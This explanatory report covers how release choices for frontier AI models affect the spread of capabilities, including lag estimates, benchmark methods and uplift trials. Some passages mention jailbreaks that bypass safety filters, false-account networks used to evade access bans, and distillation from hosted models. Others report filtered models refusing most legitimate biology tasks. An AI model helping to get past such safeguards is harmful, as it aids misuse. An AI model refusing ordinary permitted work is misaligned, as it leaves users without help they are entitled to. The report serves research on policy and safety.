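# How Public Access to Frontier AI Models Affects the Spread of Their Capabilities

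## What release, access and diffusion mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given date. The few companies that build such models decide who may use them and when. A company that finishes a model could open it to the public at once, wait six months, or keep it for its own staff indefinitely. The choice affects people who would use the model, for good or ill, and rival developers, who may learn from it how to build their own. Diffusion commonly means the spread of a capability to more actors, whether they gain the ability to use it or to produce it.

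### Forms of access

Developers can choose how open to make a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from fully closed to fully open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with seven levels. It separates, for instance, chat applications from programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to the model. Four forms of access are enough to follow how capabilities spread.

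| Form of access | What an outsider receives | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | No use of the model; at most some published test results | Monitor, restrict or shut down all use |
| Selected partners | Use through the developer's service, often for agreed purposes and with fewer filters | Vet each user, set terms, keep logs, end a partner's access |
| Public hosted access | Answers from the model, usually behind filters | Filter requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts, withdraw the model |
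| Open weights | The trained parameters, to run, study and modify | Publish a better version, but not recall copies or watch private use |

Developers can use a model internally without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as deployment within the company that develops the system. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe laboratories that increasingly rely on such models to automate their own AI research. They cite a disclosure by the American company Anthropic that its staff became on average four times as productive with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. If gains of that size carry over into research, a developer may pull further ahead of its rivals while it withholds a model. Outsiders learn little about internal deployment. A Californian law, SB 53, requires developers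 to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not specify what information about these deployments developers should disclose.

Mythos Preview also went through the next form of access, release to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April Anthropic therefore offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with launch partners and more than 40 other organisations; Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* records a later extension to about 150 more. Developers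 do not always choose the partners alone. When OpenAI, another American developer, finished GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it planned to share the model first with a small group at the Trump administration's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

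Public hosted access can provide much less than a model's full capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products, released on 9 June 2026, that share a single set of weights. Vetted partners received Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. The public received Fable 5, the same model behind classifiers, which are automated filters that detect requests about certain subjects. When a classifier detects a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On cybersecurity tests Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher at skills such as writing exploits. So long as the filters work, the public can use the model but not that capability. However, Anthropic predicted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that someone would eventually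 find a "universal jailbreak", a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly. It keeps 30 days of customer data partly to catch attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Open weights remove most of these controls. Anyone who downloads the parameters can retrain the model to drop its safeguards, and although hosting sites can delete their copies, Bengio and colleagues note that motivated users can still find others. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that local copies also let users audit and adapt a model themselves, whereas a hosted service may expose their prompts to the provider. A developer can move from hosted access to open weights at any time but cannot reverse that decision. Even hosted access is only partly reversible, because customers keep any answers they saved before it was withdrawn.

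### Using a capability and producing it

Fable 5 is an unusually clear example of use spreading without production. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The company could comply only by switching the model off for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script sending the model a greeting about once a minute. It received a reply at 6:57 pm Pacific time and an error a minute later. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and after the switch-off those people could not run it, let alone make another. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after the government relented (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

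The ability to produce a model spreads differently from access to one. Bengio and colleagues recount that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. If OpenAI had closed every customer account that day, DeepSeek would still have had its model and the staff and methods to train another. DeepSeek was in this case a follower, meaning a developer that reaches a capability after another developer has shown it.

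The two kinds of diffusion need separate measurements, because a country's share of AI users would be a poor guide to its ability to build models. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) measures use as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. In the first quarter of 2026, that share was 17.8% worldwide, 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. Yet the United States leads in developing frontier models, as Microsoft noted when the country ranked 24th in use.

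Open weights fall between the two. Someone who downloads a model can keep it permanently and adapt it, which is more than a customer of a hosted service can do, but they could not have trained it from scratch and may not be able to train its successor.

### How developers make a model

The stages of training make the difference between using and producing clearer. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction errors. Bengio and colleagues write that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant.

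Post-training then shapes the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of the answer. Much of the recent improvement in capabilities has come from post-training and letting models compute for longer before they answer.

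Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at around 10²³ FLOP and describes GPT-4 (2023) as probably the first model to pass 10²⁵. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

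A hosted service gives users a model's answers without revealing its weights, training data or code. A rival can use those answers as examples for fine-tuning, or use the hosted model to grade the attempts of the model it is training with reinforcement learning. The rival must still get the chips for pretraining, or start from a base model someone else has published. Hosted access therefore helps a rival more directly with post-training than with pretraining, and how much it helps overall depends partly on how much of a model's ability comes from each.

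### The two rival claims

People who want developers to hold models back often argue that access accelerates the spread of capabilities. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it explained why Fable 5 has filters against requests to help build frontier models. It was worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" without matching safeguards. The opposing claim is that capabilities arrive regardless, and Pilz and colleagues describe a mechanism for this. As chips become cheaper and algorithms more efficient, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it each year. They call this the access effect, although it does not involve access to anyone else's model. The effect relies on efficiency gains reaching everybody, which their simple model of this effect assumes.

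Both claims compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. For one follower and one capability, let R be the time the follower needs if the leader releases its model, and W the time it needs if the leader withholds it. The acceleration due to release is W − R. Suppose R is eight months and W is fourteen. Then release sped the follower up by six months, and the capability would have arrived regardless. The claims conflict only if "regardless" means "just as soon", so that W equals R. After a release, observers can measure R but not W, so a short lag between leader and follower does not by itself show whether the release sped the follower up.

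People can use a hosted model, as opposed to producing one, from the day it opens. The dispute is over whether they already had an adequate substitute, meaning another model or method good enough for the specific task. When Anthropic objected to the suspension in June, it argued that they did. The bypass that apparently alarmed the government amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic wanted its own product restored, so its word is not strong evidence. Even if it was right, its claim covers one modest task and would not show whether the public had any substitute for Mythos 5's ability to write exploits.

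Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk can compound over successive releases. Each developer might correctly observe that its new model is only slightly ahead of what people can already get, but after ten such releases the public has a much stronger model than before, and no single release accounts for most of the difference.

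### The routes of spread

Capabilities can reach other actors by at least five routes:

- Direct use: people do tasks with the hosted model, for as long as the developer lets them.
- Distillation: a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- Imitation after a demonstration: a launch proves that something is possible, and followers redirect their research towards it without copying any outputs.
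- Competition: a launch threatens rivals' sales or standing, and they spend more or release sooner.
- Independent arrival: a follower gets there without using the leader's released model, through its own research, public knowledge and cheaper computing.

A follower succeeds by whichever route delivers first, so the effect of closing one route depends on how fast the others are. In Commey's model, each route has a constant chance per unit of time of delivering an adequate substitute, and the expected wait is one divided by the sum of these rates. If distillation and independent work each have a rate of 0.5 per year, the expected wait is one year, and closing off distillation doubles it to two. If independent work instead has a rate of 2 per year, the wait is 0.4 years with distillation and 0.5 without, so the same restriction adds about five weeks. These numbers are invented, and the model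 treats the routes as independent of one another, which they probably are not, since a striking demonstration may well prompt more independent work.

Capabilities can also spread even when a developer withholds access to a model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's permission, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. To imitate a model or compete with it, rivals need to know only that it exists and roughly what it can do. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but on 7 April it published a system card of more than 200 pages that included benchmark scores.

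## How far followers trail the frontier, and how the lag is measured

The lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a follower's model of equal measured capability. Outsiders can observe it, so arguments about how fast capabilities spread usually start there. Estimates published since October 2025 mostly fall between two and ten months. Much of the variation comes from how researchers measure capability and which dates they compare.

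### From test scores to months

Evaluators first run many models on the same tasks. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, drew on 15 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and 35 models. An average of raw scores would be a poor guide to capability, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and not every model has taken all of them. CAISI therefore fits a common scale using item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

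p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A computer searches for the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten.

In May 2026 CAISI published scores on this scale for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means that its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, so the two models would get similar scores on an easy test despite the large gap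 between them.

The lag is then the time between the follower's release and that of the earlier leading model it matches. CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at eight months because it judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro's score had a margin of error of 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks. Choosing different tests can change the measured lag by much more.

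### One follower, two lags

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also a government body, used a simpler method in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared the models' results directly on two kinds of hacking test, rather than fitting a common scale. The study focused on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

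The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight as needing an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 131 days earlier, on 5 February. Clark (2026) reports this lag as 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*.

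The second kind of test was a long attack on a simulated network. One such test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025, so it trailed by 6.7 months. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer long tests. AISI also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan.

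DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differed more between short and long tasks. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. On the long attack it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months before it and was not a leading model at hacking even then, so DeepSeek's lag there was more than seven months.

### The main estimates

The most widely used overall measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. By November 2026 the record was 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) credit to Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

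In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by three months on average. It repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and estimated an average lag of four months. For each day in the period, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the lags over all the days.

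The estimated lag depends on how Epoch defined "significantly better". Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and recomputed the index each time. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the leader in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it was probably somewhat worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

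A separate analysis by Epoch AI compared countries. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The longest gap followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. Epoch found a lag of three months for open models over much the same years, even though nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. The two lags differ partly because the country comparison uses a stricter rule, treating two models as equal only if they are within one ECI point of each other. The open group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama series.

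CAISI's overall estimates for individual Chinese models are close to that seven-month average. It put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. It also found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

The estimates from autumn 2026 each concern a single skill. Epoch AI's running list of its research, *Open-weight models*, includes a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) examined GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. They used a cyber version of the ECI, which Epoch AI had built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of how well a model can construct exploits. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated a lag of 5.7 months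 in hacking by measuring how long a human would need for the tasks a model can complete. According to The Decoder, that length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models could handle tasks about half as long as the leaders could.

It is hard to say whether followers are catching up. AISI reports that the lag in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag grew from three months to four, but the first figure covers almost three years and the second covers five months, so the one-month difference is weak evidence of a trend.

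### Why the estimates differ

Several evaluators have tested the same two models, which makes it easier to see how the method affects the measured lag. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 Pro three to six months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, though, CAISI found V4 Pro about level with models only two months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the software developer yaroslavvb used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis to date both models.

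| Tests | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by the developer | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4.3 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | More than 7 months | 6.7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | About 6 months |

Developers have a reason to report the benchmarks on which their models do well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included some that outsiders cannot obtain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private and nine public benchmarks and also finds a wider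 gap on the private ones, where open models are eight to ten months behind, compared with four to six months on the public ones.

Epoch suggests that the makers of open models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. If so, the longer lags are more accurate for users whose work does not resemble a well-known test. But private tests may also cover different skills. V4 Pro might be further behind at rewriting a whole program than at fixing one fault, even if DeepSeek had never seen a benchmark. These comparisons do not separate the two explanations.

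The measured lag depends a good deal on which skills are tested. On a set of secondary-school mathematics problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 98% and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, at 95%. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 reached 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. An index that weights the mathematics heavily will make GLM-5.2 look level with Mythos Preview. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models of all periods by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the era in which it was designed. To address this, CAISI weights subjects equally in its overall score and fits a separate scale for hacking. On the hacking scale, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, as it did on AISI's short tasks.

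Two researchers using the same scores can calculate different lags. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the model that K2.6 caught up with, gives a lag of 8.4 months. Epoch counts from the last day on which the leader was no better than the follower. Going by the best estimates alone, that was the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, which gives a lag of five months. Both methods are reasonable, because the first counts from when the capability first appeared and the second from when the frontier moved beyond K2.6.

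Epoch's daily average also makes the lag longer than it was on release day, because after K2.6 came out, the measured lag grew by one day every day until a better open model replaced it. *How far behind are open models?* instead credits an open model with closing every gap that no earlier open model had closed. Kimi K2.5 therefore appears in its data with a lag of ten months on one benchmark, although the paper says the model's actual lag was shorter.

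Some reports measure the gap in performance instead of time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3%. Such percentages depend on where the scale starts and are a poor guide to the lag in time. Epoch's average gap in early 2026 was eight ECI points, only about 5% of the leader's score, but it was as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months.

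The conditions of a test affect the result too:

- *Prompts.* CAISI gave the models a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower.
- *Computing budget.* Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million tokens, but only 3.1 hours with two million. AISI gave every model the same token limit, although a full attempt at a long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A user with a fixed sum of money could let V4 Pro try many more times, so the lag at equal cost may be shorter.
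- *Filters.* CAISI measured the American models with their external filters switched off. The public versions have those filters, while GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. For a would-be attacker the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the measured one.
- *Number of tasks.* A few tasks give an imprecise score, as with Moonshot's later Kimi K3, which the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed on the scale using a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

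The most informative lag for tracking the spread of a dangerous skill is one that an independent evaluator measured on that skill, using some private tests. By this measure, the open models of mid-2026 were roughly four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. An overall index is more useful for judging whether a follower can compete with the leader generally. For that overall lag, CAISI's estimate of six to eight months seems more credible than the two or three months that public benchmarks suggest.

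### When the clock starts

All these estimates date a model from its release, but a developer may have it for months before then. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and opened it to customers on 16 April 2025. A follower that matches o3 is almost four months further behind if the lag is counted from the announcement rather than from the April release. That difference is as long as Epoch's average lag for open models in 2026. However, the version OpenAI sold in April may not have been the one it demonstrated in December.

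Mythos Preview raises the same problem, since Anthropic's staff used an early version for six weeks before the company announced the model, and the follower's dates are uncertain as well. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but Axios, in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), reported that it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an article from Anthropic, present GLM-5.3 as the arrival of the ability that had led the company to restrict Mythos Preview. If the two models are equal, the lag could be any of these:

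| Start of the clock | To GLM-5.3's announcement | To the planned release of its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview (24 February) | 5.6 months | 6.1 months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | 4.2 months | 4.7 months |

GLM-5.3 may not equal Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues call GLM-5.3's exploit-building strong, which is a weaker claim than equality, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see an unrestricted rival. Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months does not settle the matter, because the result depends on the date from which the months are counted back. Counting from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised the finding on 23 October as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", and counting from that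 day gives late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview's announcement.

The correction for internal use is simple in principle. Let h_L be the time for which the leader holds a working model before release, and h_F the time for which the follower does. Then:

internal lag = public lag + h_L − h_F.

If Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview counts as its release, GLM-5.3 has a public lag of 4.7 months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for 1.4 months before the announcement (h_L), and Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least half a month before releasing it (h_F). The internal lag is therefore at most 5.6 months (4.7 + 1.4 − 0.5), and it is shorter if Z.ai had a working GLM-5.3 for some time before announcing it.

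Outsiders rarely know either holding time. Even the completion date may be unclear, since a developer produces many versions during post-training and the first one that staff use can be weaker than the one it eventually releases. The resulting error can change over time. If leaders start to hold their models for three months instead of one, while followers carry on as before, the public lag shrinks by two months. Followers then appear to be catching up even though neither group's research has changed pace. Epoch similarly warns that its estimates may understate the true gap, because leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

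The best date from which to measure the lag depends on how the capability spreads. For distillation, the lag should be measured from the day hosted access opens, because a rival can't train on a model's answers until it has access to them. Imitation after a demonstration can begin as soon as the capability is announced. Comparisons of how advanced two developers' research is should ideally use the dates when each developer achieved the capability internally.

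### Why a lag is not a counterfactual

The lag between a leader's model and a follower's does not show whether access to the first helped produce the second. Suppose a leader opens a model in January and a follower releases an equally capable one in May. The follower may have trained on the leader's answers and been unable to build its model without them, in which case the capability would not have spread to this follower if the leader had withheld its model. Or the follower may have started its own project the year before, never used the leader's model, and would have released in May whatever the leader did. An evaluator would record the same test scores and the same four-month lag in both cases.

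If lags shorten over time, followers may have become better at learning from released models, but they may equally have more chips or better researchers, or leaders may be waiting longer to release their models. Access could even slow some followers, if a company that can rent a good model cheaply decides not to train its own.

Matching models by score can also mislead readers about which release helped a follower. GLM-5.2 equals Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but Z.ai may not have learned anything from Opus 4.6. It might have used answers from Opus 4.5, from an OpenAI model, or from none of these. If the help came from earlier models, withholding Opus 4.6 alone would have changed little, even though access in general had sped Z.ai up. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence of how followers trained their models, or a comparison with followers that had less access.

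AISI treats the lag of four to seven months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get equal capabilities without the same safeguards. The reason for the lag does not matter for this purpose, provided leaders keep releasing their models as before. If leaders began to withhold them, defenders might gain a year or no time at all, and they could not predict which from past lags.

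## What people gain by using a hosted model

Someone who could never train a language model can open an account with a hosted service and use one within minutes. The customer needs no chips, training data or research staff, so no other route spreads a capability as quickly. How much the customer gains is harder to establish, because it depends on what the developer permits and how well the customer could have managed without the model.

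### Limits on access

Price is a weak barrier for most purposes. Even AISI's long simulated attack on a computer network cost only about $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5. Cheap models can have dangerous skills too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including Luna, the cheapest to run, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

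Some developers exclude whole countries. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial services that resell access through large networks of false accounts, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and has an interest in showing that Chinese developers depend on American models, but it had little reason to exaggerate how easily they got around its own ban. Regional bans therefore make access more expensive and less convenient for a determined organisation, but do not reliably prevent it.

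Identity checks are meant to catch such accounts. Anthropic has tightened them in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which people most often abused to open false accounts. Developers go further with the models most capable at hacking and choose their customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

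Everyone else gets the filtered model, so its skill at tasks the filters block is of little use to them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a product manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters would divert some legitimate security work to the older Opus 4.8. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested the later Fable 5.1 and found that it refused a wide range of biological requests, answering only seven of 100 tasks on one benchmark.

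Filters were much less of an obstacle in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked people without biology training to work on problems relevant to biological weapons with public models from 2025. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the safeguards.

A developer can also cut off access to a hosted model, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. Customers kept the code and plans they already had but could no longer use the model to help with new problems. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept working.

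### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model, because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on a dangerous biological skill. In a real laboratory, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that mimic making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the web and watch videos, and 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of those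 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%).

The trial found no uplift on its main measure, but it could easily have missed some. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That result is compatible with models cutting completion by three quarters or more than doubling it. If, for example, models raised the chance of success at each of three steps from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would almost double, from 6.4% to 12.5%, but a trial of this size would usually fail to detect the difference.

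Participants with models did make more progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Over the eight weeks, however, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

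A common explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work needs hands-on skill, which text cannot convey. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began at a desk, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as passing this step because their orders included the right pieces. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

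The models often gave wrong advice about which pieces to use, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. However, the people who chose the right pieces in 2025 may have been better at laboratory work, in which case correct advice would help the rest less than the 41% suggests.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. They compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks that took up to 13 hours. Of the 57 participants, ten alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 worked under one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert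 scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models.

The two biology studies are compatible. Many of Zhang and colleagues' tasks asked participants to pick the correct statements from a list, so someone who got a good answer from the model had little left to do. In the laboratory, participants had to make a long series of correct decisions and then carry them out. The larger figure is therefore better evidence about planning and troubleshooting than about the ability to produce anything.

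The most relevant trial for ordinary technical work is *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR randomly assigned researchers to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task suits AI agents well because they can measure the program's running time after every change. Work without such a clear score may speed up less.

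### What the comparison group had

A trial measures uplift relative to whatever the comparison group could use. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the control group's computers, and Zhang and colleagues had participants avoid Google's AI summaries. Their results therefore compare using language models with having the web but no language models. No single developer can recreate that second condition by withholding its next model, because people would use the models already available.

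METR's comparison is closer to the decision a developer faces. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers would still have had Opus 4.6. The factor of 1.8 estimates how much they would have lost on this task if Opus 4.6 was their best alternative. But they could also have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and if it was more useful for the task than Opus 4.6, the loss would have been smaller.

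When two models have been compared with the same baseline, the gain from using one instead of the other is the ratio of their results. Suppose people are four times as accurate with a new model as with web search, and three times as accurate with the best model they could otherwise use. The new model then makes them 4/3, or about 1.33, times as accurate as they would otherwise be, so the fourfold figure would greatly overstate the effect of its release.

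None of these trials gave the comparison group an open-weight model, the obvious substitute for people excluded from hosted services. METR's trial offers a rough approximation of that comparison, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. Those tasks don't show whether GLM-5.2 is also as good as Opus 4.6 for speeding up training software.

### Availability and effective use

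Many more people have access to these models than use them. Microsoft put worldwide use at 17.8% in early 2026, which includes both people who asked one question and people who work with an agent all day. Regular use is more common in some occupations. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 47% of developers said they used AI tools daily.

Even regular users may get less from a model than it can provide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Some participants evidently didn't ask for the best answer, or received it and chose another. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using models, and still found no clear relation between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

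Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports on a study involving Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that AI saves scientists substantial time but that they spend part of it checking the results. Checking is harder for novices, who may be unable to tell a sound answer from a plausible mistake.

Customers also cannot hand over the whole job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the regular work of their research organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Someone who knows what good work looks like still has to find and fix the shortcomings.

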